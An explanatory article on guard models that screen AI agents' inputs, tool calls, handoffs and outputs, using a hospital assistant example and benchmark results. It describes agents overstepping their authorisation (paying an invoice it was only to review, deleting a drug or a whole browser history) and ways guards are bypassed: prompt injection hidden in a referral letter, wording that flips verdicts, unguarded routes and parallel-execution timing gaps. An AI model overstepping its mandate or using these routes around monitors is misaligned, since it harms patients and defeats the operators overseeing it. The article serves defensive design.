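# Safety guard models as the last line of defence in AI agent systems

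## Guard models and the agent systems they protect

A guard model, or guard, is a model used only to judge whether a text or proposed action is safe enough to pass. It runs beside the AI system that chats with users or carries out their tasks, reads that system's inputs or outputs, and returns a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Ordinary software then forwards or blocks the item. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls this a "guardrail model" and uses "guardrails" for the wider set of rules and filters around it. Developers built the early guards to moderate chatbots, where the immediate harm is a piece of text. Many guards now work in systems that also send messages, run code and change records, where a wrong verdict can let a harmful action through.

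### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts on other systems, usually over many steps. To build one, a developer gives the model descriptions of some tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and wraps it in a program that looks for tool calls in its output. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces either another call or a final answer. The full record of one run, including its instructions, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory.

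Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, write this loop in symbols. The user sets a task x. At step i the agent takes an action aᵢ and receives an observation oᵢ, so after t steps the history is τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)). The agent draws its next action from π(· | x, τₜ), a probability distribution that depends on the task and the whole history. A guard takes the same two inputs and returns a verdict rₜ = G(x, τₜ). Because the history includes every earlier observation, a hostile sentence in a search result at step 2 can still influence what the agent does at step 9.

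Many systems split the work among several agents. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which separate models handle retrieval, planning or code execution and exchange intermediate outputs. A handoff is the point where one agent passes a task or a result to another. Agents usually pass plain text, and the receiving agent may have no reliable way to tell the other agent's findings from instructions that someone planted in the text.

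### One request through a hospital assistant

A hospital assistant might be built from three agents. A retrieval agent searches patient charts and drug references, a planning agent decides what to do, and a records agent can write to the chart. A doctor types a request to check whether a new blood thinner interacts with anything the patient already takes, and to update the patient's medication list.

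The first place for a guard is on the input, before any agent reads the request, and Hossain and colleagues describe guards in this position. An input guard could block a staff member's request for a celebrity's test results. It could also block a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model break its rules. The doctor's request is harmless, so the guard lets it through.

The retrieval agent now makes two tool calls, one to fetch the medication list and one to look up interactions. Later the records agent makes a third, to write to the chart. A tool-call guard reads each call before the program runs it. A call's wording alone is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. If the doctor had asked only for a check, a call that deletes the old drug from the list would be harmful even though it named the right patient and the right drug. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026)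 describes a similar case, in which an agent with permission only to review an invoice pays it, to the right vendor and in the right amount. A tool-call guard therefore needs the user's instruction as well as the call, and some newer guards judge whole trajectories for this reason.

Guards at this position also differ in what they check for. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on search calls and on attempts to abuse a code interpreter, according to the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. IBM's Granite Guardian guards can check whether a function call is valid. In an example from IBM, the guard flags a call because the agent passes a video's ID under a parameter name that the tool does not have. A harmful call, such as one that empties a patient's chart, could pass that check if it is well formed.

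The example has two handoffs, from the retrieval agent to the planning agent and from the planning agent to the records agent. Suppose a scanned referral letter in the chart contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to email the chart to an outside address. The doctor didn't type the instruction, so it never passed through the input guard. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. In this layout, a guard on the first handoff is the earliest one that could catch it.

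A guard at the output, the last stage, reads the final answer before the doctor does and could withhold it if it contained another patient's details. It could not undo the change the agent made to the chart one step earlier.

Guarding all four kinds of place would require seven checks for this request: one on the input, three on tool calls, two on handoffs and one on the output. Each check takes time and computing power. An operator who guards only the input leaves the other six points unchecked.

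### How developers build a guard

Developers build most guards by training general-purpose language models further on labelled examples. Many later designs follow Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and had an in-house red team (staff who attack models to find their faults) label 13,997 prompts and responses. Llama Guard's input consists of a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a statement of whose message to judge, the conversation, and the required answer format.

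Inan and colleagues wanted developers to be able to change the written list of categories, so they altered some of the training examples by deleting from the list every category that a harmful item violated and changing the item's label to "safe". A "safe" verdict therefore means only that the guard found no violation of the listed categories, and the content may still be harmful.

Llama Guard 3's default list of categories, printed in full in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, includes one that rules out specialised medical advice. A hospital assistant gives almost entirely that kind of advice, so the hospital would have to delete the category, rewrite it, or train the guard further on its own material.

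To build WildGuard, the guard model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a general model, on 86,759 items, most of them synthetic. They deliberately included harmless prompts that look harmful, like a question about how to kill a Python process, because a guard that reacted to the word "kill" would block a programmer. For Granite Guardian, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (*Granite Guardian*, 2025) had three people label each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, then added synthetic data, including jailbreaks. They use a template to put a written definition of one risk into the prompt and ask whether the message is harmful under that definition.

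All of this further training is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The training software compares the model's output on each example with the desired output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to narrow the gap. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them, called an adapter. In place of a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α sets the strength of the correction. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8, or 0.4% as many. Hossain and colleagues used rank 8 and α = 16 when they fine-tuned guards, and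 IBM publishes ready-made adapters for Granite Guardian.

A fine-tuned guard can behave differently even though its original weights are frozen, because it computes with the sum of those weights and the correction learned in fine-tuning. A small correction in the right place can change any verdict. Unless the developer adds another training signal, the guard learns only from the new examples. If those examples never require it to recognise a harmful request, ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise it for losing that ability.

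### What a verdict looks like

Guards differ in the exact text they return. For the three guards above, the documented formats are these:

| Guard | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | "unsafe", then a second line of category codes such as "S1,S2" | "safe" |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | "Yes" | "No" |
| WildGuard, judging a request | "Harmful request: yes", followed by two lines about the response | "Harmful request: no", followed by the same two lines |

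Granite Guardian answers "Yes" when the risk is present, so "Yes" means that the item should not pass. It is easy to misread as approval. According to IBM's *Granite guardian models*, version 3.0 outputs only this one-word answer.

WildGuard's other two lines are "Response refusal" and "Harmful response". In the example on AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant declines to answer. WildGuard returns yes for the harmful request, yes for the refusal and no for the harmful response. The refusal line records that the assistant refused, not that WildGuard did. A correct verdict from WildGuard, Llama Guard or Granite Guardian does not contain a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". This matters for a later fine-tuning experiment whose scoring relied on refusal keywords.

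Because the verdict is generated text, the operator also needs a parser, code that turns the text into a decision to pass or block. The parser has to match the guard and even its version. The sample code in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* shows that this version returns a confidence level next to its label. Version 3.3 puts its yes or no between score tags, with optional reasoning before it. A guard from NVIDIA returns three named fields in JSON, a standard data format, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3 1 nemotron safety guard 8b v3*. IBM warns that developers should use Granite Guardian only in its yes/no mode and with the specified template, since other uses may produce unexpected or unsafe output.

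Llama Guard's output can also be turned into a score. The first token (a word or piece of a word) gives the decision, and Meta uses the probability the model assigns to that token as the score for "unsafe". The operator can then choose a threshold and block everything that scores above it.

Newer guards are not limited to the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the operator's policy. To produce these labels, the team trained pairs of models on differently balanced data, so that one tended to flag content and the other to pass it, and marked items as controversial when the two models' labels differed (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Operators can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The standard version outputs its label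 and a harm category as text, which *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic language models, extracts by pattern matching. A streaming version classifies a response token by token as the main model generates it, so that software can cut the response off partway.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard relies more on written policy. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists it as a 20-billion-parameter guard with custom categories, which means that the operator defines harm instead of using a fixed list.

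### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard can go wrong in two ways. It can let a harmful item through, or it can block a harmless one. Suppose a guard reads 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 20%, and always equals 1 minus recall. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the guard blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Many papers on guards report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here 0.71). Two guards can have the same F1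 even if one misses far more harmful items than the other.

Unlike the other rates above, precision necessarily depends on how common harm is. If the same guard, with 80% recall and a 5% false-block rate, checks 100,000 items of which 100 are harmful, it still blocks 80 harmful items but also blocks 4,995 harmless ones. Its precision falls below 2%. In a hospital where nearly every request is legitimate, almost every alarm would be false. Staff would be tempted to raise the threshold, which would reduce false blocks but increase misses.

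These rates cover only the items that a guard reads. If the hospital runs a guard only on the input, a harmful write to a patient's chart doesn't appear in the table or affect the guard's measured miss rate.

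## What makes a guard the last line of defence

Hossain and colleagues write that guards hold a "privileged position" in multi-agent systems, as "the last line of defense before a harmful prompt reaches an agent". Some guards hold that position and others only appear to, depending mostly on the system around them.

### The privileged position

A guard is the last line of defence against a harm if it can block the item that would cause the harm, the components after it accept whatever it passes without checking it again, and nothing later would stop the harm.

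A guard can block content only if the surrounding software waits for its verdict and acts on it. Agentgateway's *bedrock guardrails* describes two settings for a product that relays traffic between agents and the services they use. The default setting, "reject", blocks content that the guard flags, while "audit" records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. Even a guard with perfect recall would stop nothing in audit mode. Operators may have good reason to use that mode for a while, for instance to count false blocks before they let the guard interrupt real work.

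People design the rest of the system to trust items that the guard has passed. Hossain and colleagues describe guards as a static layer that operators assume will stay aligned whatever else changes in the pipeline. In the hospital assistant, the planning agent would probably act on a request that the input guard had passed without checking again whether it was legitimate, and a developer who knew about the guard might see no need to add such a check. The guard's verdict may not justify that much trust, because Llama Guard checks only the categories on its list, and a hospital's list may have no category for deleting the wrong drug from a chart.

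Whether a guard is the last line of defence depends on the harm, because a later check may stop some harms and not others. No other check comes between the assistant's output guard and the doctor's screen, so that guard is the last line of defence against leaking another patient's details. It can't prevent a wrong entry in the chart, because that happens before the guard checks the output.

### First line, last line and only line

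A guard is the first line of defence if nothing has checked the item before it. It is the only line if it is both first and last. The same guard can move from one position to another when the operator changes something elsewhere, as these variants of the hospital assistant show:

| Guard | Harm | Earlier check | Later barrier | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | A curious employee gets a celebrity's test results | None | The chart system refuses staff who are not treating the patient | First line |
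| Input guard | The same | None | None: any employee can open any chart, and the agent complies | Only line |
| Tool-call guard on chart writes | The records agent deletes a drug that the patient still takes | Input guard | None | Last line |

Hossain and colleagues call input guards the last line of defence "before a harmful prompt reaches an agent". An input guard is the first check on a request, but it also stands directly in front of the agent, so the claim is true almost by definition. But a prompt that reaches an agent has not yet harmed anyone. If the input guard passes the request for the celebrity's results, the agent may still refuse it, a tool-call guard may block the search, or the chart system may reject the employee's credentials. The input guard is the last line of defence against harm only where all of these later checks would fail or are missing.

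Of these barriers, an agent's own refusals are less reliable than its permissions. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on harmless data cut general-purpose models' refusal rates by up to about 55 percentage points. An agent that a hospital has specialised through such training may therefore refuse much less than the original model. A chart system that rejects an agent's credentials, by contrast, does so however the prompt is worded.

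The phrase "last line of defense" is also a premise of the study and not one of its findings. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned guards in a single-agent setting and did not run a live pipeline of several agents, so they did not observe what happens after a guard passes a harmful prompt. Their premise is sound for a system whose agents have broad permissions and whose operator put the only check at the entrance. An operator can test it for a given system by picking a harm, supposing that the guard returns "safe", and tracing what would happen next. (Later barriers may also tend to fail on the same items as the guard, which is a separate problem.)

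At least one developer of frontier models, the most capable of their time, now makes release depend on its guards. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it can improve its "misuse classifiers", the filters meant to catch attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei (2026), the head of the company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

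A company is unlikely to delay launches over a redundant filter, so Anthropic seems to have judged that its other safeguards would not be enough for more capable models. This suggests that the classifiers are close to the last line of defence against some kinds of misuse, though the pause does not prove that nothing lies behind them. The pause also concerns deliberate misuse, whereas an agent can do damage while working for a user with honest intentions.

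### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out what a check in this position needs long before guard models existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel for advice. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel worried most about a malicious user who was authorised to use the system and could write programs for it. A barrier around the machine does not stop such a user. The hidden instruction in the hospital's scanned referral letter poses a similar problem, because it arrives in a document that the retrieval agent is supposed to read.

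The panel's answer was the reference monitor: a check on every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device, against a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson shows the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. For the hospital assistant it might look like this:

| | Patient's chart | Drug reference | Outside email |
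|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Read | Read | – |
| Planning agent | – | – | – |
| Records agent | Read, write | – | – |

This matrix blocks the attack in the referral letter because no agent is allowed to send outside email, so nobody has to recognise the letter as hostile. It does not stop the records agent from deleting a drug when the doctor asked only for a check, because that agent is allowed to write to the chart. A guard is needed to judge whether a permitted action suits the request.

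Guards and access matrices also have opposite defaults. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, so that anything nobody has considered stays forbidden. A guard allows whatever it finds no reason to refuse, so an unfamiliar kind of harm passes unless the guard recognises it.

Anderson sets three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* includes the second condition among its design principles as "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority.

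One of Anderson's examples shows how hard it is to meet the conditions together. On the HIS 635, a computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. When the program needed to read or write data elsewhere, the operating system did so on its behalf, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Anderson concludes that, as a general rule, programs for which the check is suspended become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. By that rule, a tool that an agent can use without passing the guard has to be as trustworthy as the guard.

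### Alteration and testing

A neural guard can partly meet the condition on tampering. The operator can keep its weights on a separate machine, make the files read-only and give the agent no credentials for that machine. The threshold, the parser and the settings that route items to the guard need the same protection, because changing any of them can disable the guard even if its weights are intact. Protecting them is harder when the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts them. Developers also alter guards on purpose, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a guard.

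An attacker can also change a guard's verdict without changing its weights. The guard computes its verdict from text that the attacker may have written, so careful wording can turn "unsafe" into "safe". Protecting the weights file therefore does not fully protect the verdict. Anderson's access list does not give attackers this option, because an entry in an access matrix stays the same whatever a referral letter contains.

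The condition on size is the one a neural guard clearly fails. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion weights. The program that multiplies them is fairly short, but the guard's behaviour depends on the weights, and nobody can tell from reading them which inputs the guard will label "safe". Saltzer and Schroeder explain that this matters for protection in particular because mistakes that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, since normal users rarely try improper things. They therefore called for techniques such as line-by-line inspection of the software, which is practical only when the design is small and simple.

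The remaining option is to test the guard on samples. Suppose a guard blocks all 300 harmful items in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have had about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That holds only for items drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker looks for items that are different. Anderson made a related point about "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

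The ordinary code around a guard needs testing, and it can be small enough to test thoroughly. OpenAI publishes two versions of a short example in which a guard is meant to stop customers from using a support agent for their maths homework. *Guardrails* has the condition reversed, so the code blocks a request when the classifier reports that it is not homework. This would let homework through and turn away the support agent's real customers. *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition. Running the faulty version once is enough to reveal the mistake, but no single run could show as much about the classifier that the code calls.

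### Coverage

Whether the system always consults the guard depends mainly on how developers connect the parts, rather than on neural networks, so in principle developers can meet this condition in full. Ordinary software has a poor record of meeting it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, concludes that some of the 1975 principles became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access) "have failed to thrive".

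Coverage is the share of an agent's inputs and actions that reach the guard. If harmful items are spread evenly over guarded and unguarded points, a guard with coverage c and miss rate m stops a share c(1 − m) of them. A guard with 60% coverage and a 20% miss rate therefore stops 48% of harmful items. Halving the miss rate would raise this to 54%, while raising coverage to 90% would bring it to 72%. An even spread is a generous assumption, since an attacker who knows of an unguarded point can send everything through it, and the guard then stops nothing. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) states the general limit that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed.

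In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, gaps in coverage can arise even when developers follow the documentation. The SDK's checks, called guardrails, are functions that the developer writes. A guardrail can pass the item it is checking to a guard model and raise an alarm that halts the run. According to OpenAI, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the chain, and an output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer. A tool guardrail covers only the function tools the developer attaches it to.

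Suppose the hospital builds its assistant with this kit and gives each of the three agents both an input guardrail and an output guardrail. Only two of the six ever run. These are the input guardrail on the retrieval agent, which comes first, and the output guardrail on whichever agent writes the final answer. The other four look like protection in the code but never run. The doctor's request could be checked at seven points, and the agent-level guardrails cover two of them. Adding tool guardrails to all three tool calls would bring the total to five and leave both handoffs unchecked.

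Anderson noted a problem similar to unchecked handoffs in computer networks, where computers accepted one another's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the sender was secure. The SDK also offers tool guardrails, which are another way to deal with the referral letter. A tool guardrail can inspect both the call to a function tool and the result, and it can replace the result with a rejection message. If attached to the tool that fetches the chart, it could catch the hidden instruction before any agent reads it, which is earlier than a guard on the first handoff could.

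OpenAI says its tool guardrails do not cover the tools it hosts itself or three built-in tools, which operate a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to files. A shell command can delete a directory or send data to another machine, so these guardrails miss some of the most powerful things an agent can do. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands and file edits, which pauses the run until a person or a policy accepts or rejects the call. Approval also works after a handoff or inside a nested agent, where agent-level guardrails may not run.

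OpenAI warns developers about the limits of agent-level checks and advises them to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Its advice is stricter for authorised cybersecurity work, where an agent may attack systems with their owner's consent. It says developers should check each sensitive call's target, arguments and timing against the agreed scope, and enforce separate limits on files, network access and identity. If the network refuses connections to hosts outside the scope, the guard is no longer the last line of defence for those hosts, because the network blocks the connection even when the guard wrongly allows it. Applications built with the SDK do not inherit the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so developers have to add their own.

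Defaults matter in other products too. Kong makes a gateway that passes traffic between applications and AI models, and it offers a policy that sends this traffic to guards from Amazon Web Services (AWS). By default the policy checks only input, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, so operators have to change a setting to check the model's output as well. An operator who sees the policy block a harmful prompt could easily assume that it already checks both.

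A guard can also read an item without seeing enough to judge it. One of OpenAI's sample tool guardrails searches a call's arguments for "sk-", which it treats as the sign of a secret key, so it needs only the arguments. A guard that checks chart deletions also needs to see the doctor's request. If the developer leaves the request out of the guard's input, the deletion still counts as covered, even though the guard has no basis for a verdict.

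### Verdicts that come too late

Even a guard that receives every item can't reliably block actions if the system doesn't wait for its result. Input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK can either finish before the agent's model starts (blocking execution) or start at the same time as the model (parallel execution). Parallel execution saves time and is the default in the JavaScript version, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail detects a problem.

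Suppose, for illustration, that the guard needs 0.9 seconds to reach a verdict, while the agent needs 0.5 seconds to produce a tool call and the tool needs 0.1 seconds to carry it out. In parallel execution, the action is complete after 0.6 seconds, and the guard returns its "unsafe" verdict 0.3 seconds later. That verdict stops the rest of the run, but it is too late to recall an email or undo a payment. In blocking execution, the agent waits for the verdict, so the harmful action never starts, but every harmless request takes 1.5 seconds to reach its first result instead of 0.6.

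Parallel execution does less harm when the agent's first steps only read data, because the system can discard that data if the guard flags the input. The hospital assistant's first two tool calls only read data, and it writes to the chart later, probably after the guard's verdict. A slow guard or a short task can reverse that order, which makes this a weak guarantee for a last line of defence. OpenAI recommends blocking execution, in which the agent waits for the guard, when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky. Its homework examples set this mode explicitly, in one line, because parallel execution is the default. A tool guardrail on the chart-writing tool would close the gap, because it runs before the tool and can reject the call even if the input guardrail hasn't finished.

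The same choice arises with streamed output, which the user sees while the model is still producing it. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, defaults to the safer option, a synchronous mode that holds back each chunk of the answer until Bedrock's guardrails have scanned it (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). For agents, Bedrock scans the output every 50 characters unless the developer sets another interval (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*). A longer interval means fewer guardrail calls and larger chunks of text.

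In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk of a response immediately and scans it in the background. If the guardrail finds something inappropriate, it blocks later chunks, but the user may already have read the offending one. A sentence as short as "Maria Lopez tested positive for HIV on 3 March" could be on the screen before the scan ends. AWS also warns that its guardrails cannot mask sensitive information in this mode, which should rule out using it for any answer that might contain a patient's details.

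## How often a working guard misses harm

A working guard can misjudge an item even if it checks every item in time and the system acts on its verdicts. Suppose the hospital's guard blocked 80% of a fixed set of harmful items on the day it was installed. If it later passes an item like those in the other 20%, it is still working as it did that day, and rerunning the test would give 80% again. If the rerun gave 30%, the guard would have lost accuracy since deployment, which is a separate problem with separate remedies. The miss rates below come from guards that were working as their developers built them.

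### Fourteen guards on the same prompts

Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. Of these texts, 43,393 counted as unsafe. The table shows six of the guards, with false-block rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 16% | 46% |
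| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77% | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 31% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 75% | 7% |

The two largest of the 14 guards came 12th and 13th in recall. Harsh and colleagues call the relationship between size and recall inverse, but their correlation coefficient is slightly positive (0.21) and could easily have arisen by chance with so few guards (p = 0.48). An operator can't infer much about a guard's recall from its size.

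The percentages depend heavily on one dataset. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplies all of the safe items and 73% of the unsafe ones. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of harmful requests, supply 257 items between them. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and 93% of the items in those two sets, respectively, but only 22% of the unsafe items in RealToxicityPrompts. Part of the gap arises because the dataset labels and the guard define harm differently. Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of the profanity, but its default list has no category for swearing, so many of those "safe" verdicts were correct by its own rules. It also missed 80% of the threats, which is harder to explain by a difference in definitions.

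The labels in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven dimensions. Each score is the average of the prompt's score and the score of the text that followed it in the dataset. The guards received only the prompts, so some of them may have scored lower because of text they were not shown.

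Measured recall also depends on the cut-off for labelling a case unsafe. A cut-off of 0.3 labels 91% of the benchmark unsafe, while 0.7 labels only 24% unsafe. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Qwen Guard's recall from 71% to 92% and Llama Guard 4's from 25% to 50%. Qwen Guard ranks first throughout, so its lead is more reliable than any of the percentages.

That lead depends on treating Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If controversial items count as safe, its recall drops from 84% to 47%, which would put it tenth, and its false-block rate drops from 46% to about 7%. gpt-oss-safeguard has roughly half the recall at the same 7% false-block rate, so Qwen Guard still did better on this benchmark. But few operators would accept the setting with 84% recall, because it blocked nearly half of the harmless texts. Ordinary hospital requests would probably set off fewer false alarms than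 harmless texts from a toxicity dataset, but the benchmark has no other safe items to test this.

gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on a different set of prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The unsafe ones came from a collection of harmful requests, many disguised with attack techniques, and the safe ones came from real chatbot conversations. gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 87% on these prompts, against 38% in the 14-guard benchmark. An F1 score of F requires recall of at least F/(2 − F), which here is 77%, so the guard missed at most 23% of the harmful prompts, compared with 75% of the harmful items in the benchmark. The two tests covered different kinds of harm, and the written policies that gpt-oss-safeguard relies on may also have differed. An operator can rely on a miss rate only as far as the test resembles the system's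 own traffic.

### From prompts to tool calls

An agent's guard also has to judge actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, which tests guards on single tool calls before the agent's software runs them. The guard receives the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and, where available, descriptions of the tools. The test set has 7,188 proposed calls, taken from agents' runs on three existing test suites. In AgentHarm, users ask for harmful things. In AgentDojo, the user's request is harmless, but instructions hidden in the data are meant to divert the agent. ASB (Agent Security Bench) also includes injected instructions, and some of its tools are harmful in themselves.

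The table gives each guard's recall when controversial calls count as harmful:

| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% | 52% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a guard | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both trained to moderate text, did fairly well when the user's request was itself harmful. When the request was harmless but there was a hidden instruction, Qwen3Guard missed 98% of the harmful calls.

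GPT-4o caught every unsafe call on AgentDojo, but its accuracy was only 56%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the safe calls. Mou and colleagues conclude that an injected instruction anywhere in the history is enough to make several models flag a call, even when the agent has ignored the instruction.

TS-Guard is their own model, trained to judge whether a call is safe, whether the request is harmful, and whether the call is linked to an injected instruction. Its 94% on ASB probably overstates its ability, because some of its training data came from other parts of ASB. None of the training data came from AgentDojo, where it scored 89% and let through about one harmful call in ten, so that result better indicates how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

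### Whole trajectories

Other tests show the guard a complete run. ATBench, described in *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), has 500 artificial trajectories, half of them unsafe. They average nine turns and cover 1,575 different tools in total. A trajectory counts as unsafe if the agent does anything unsafe at any point. If the agent notices a hidden instruction and ignores it, the trajectory still counts as safe.

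Llama Guard 3 caught 7% of the unsafe trajectories, Qwen3Guard 11% and Llama Guard 4 16%. None of the three flagged a safe trajectory. Liu and colleagues explain that these guards often overlook an unsafe step in the middle of a run. The general model GPT-5.2 caught 98%, and the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG, the guard they trained for this task, caught 96%.

Both high scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose majority vote supplied the initial labels. Human experts reviewed all 227 trajectories on which the models disagreed, but only a fifth of the 273 on which they agreed. AgentDoG was trained on trajectories generated by the same process as the test trajectories, although with different tools.

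*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later measured AgentDoG's accuracy on ATBench at 62%, compared with 93% in the original paper. The test itself may have changed, since *StepGuard* cites a later paper on ATBench. The newer general model GPT-5.4 reached only 66% on the same test.

A guard that can review finished runs may be useless for approving actions one at a time. When Zheng and colleagues gave AgentDoG single tool calls, it flagged 99% of the unsafe ones but also nearly three quarters of the safe ones, so an agent could hardly get any work done if the guard blocked every call it flagged.

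StepGuard is a guard model trained on groups of trajectories that are identical up to one decision. In one version the agent then takes an unsafe action, and in the others it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. StepGuard therefore can't classify them all correctly just by noticing a suspicious document or a powerful tool. Averaged over its developers' tests, it missed about 14% of unsafe cases and blocked about 22% of safe ones.

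With StepGuard in front of a working agent, only 1.2% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent still completed 91% of its legitimate tasks. On AgentHarm, the guard cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent completed 53% of harmless tasks, down from 71%.

Judging isolated actions well does not guarantee safer results. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer when the user's request is harmless but the state of the machine creates a danger. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. The history also contains other sites, and an agent that takes the quick route of clearing the whole history deletes those too.

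The best guard tested was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model prompted to judge each action. It classified 80% of 324 test actions correctly and caught about 69% of the unsafe ones, a figure calculated from its published precision and F1 score. Its accuracy was only 50% on actions from tasks with hazards like the browser history.

They then ran an agent on 45 such tasks, with and without the guard. The agent completed 17 tasks unsafely without the guard and 15 with it. Of the two runs that no longer ended unsafely, one ended safely and the other stopped because the agent ran out of retries. The guard also stopped a run that would have ended safely, so the number of safe completions stayed at 28. A difference of two in 45 tasks could easily be luck.

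### Why actions are harder to judge

Whether a tool call is harmful depends on what the user authorised, as with the drug deleted from the hospital's medication list. After a prompt injection, the guard's input contains both the user's instructions and the injected ones, and the guard must distinguish which set has authority.

The guard also needs information about what the call will do. A tool named "sync_records" might copy a patient's chart to the next ward or to an outside company, and without a description of the tool, its name and arguments may not be enough to tell which. Mou and colleagues found that most guards were poor at recognising harmful tools even from their descriptions.

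Harm can also build up over several steps. Suppose one agent copies a chart into a shared folder, and another later makes the folder public so that a colleague can fetch a leaflet. Each call might be acceptable alone. To stop the second call, the guard has to know that the chart is in the folder, but the first agent may have copied it there much earlier in the trajectory.

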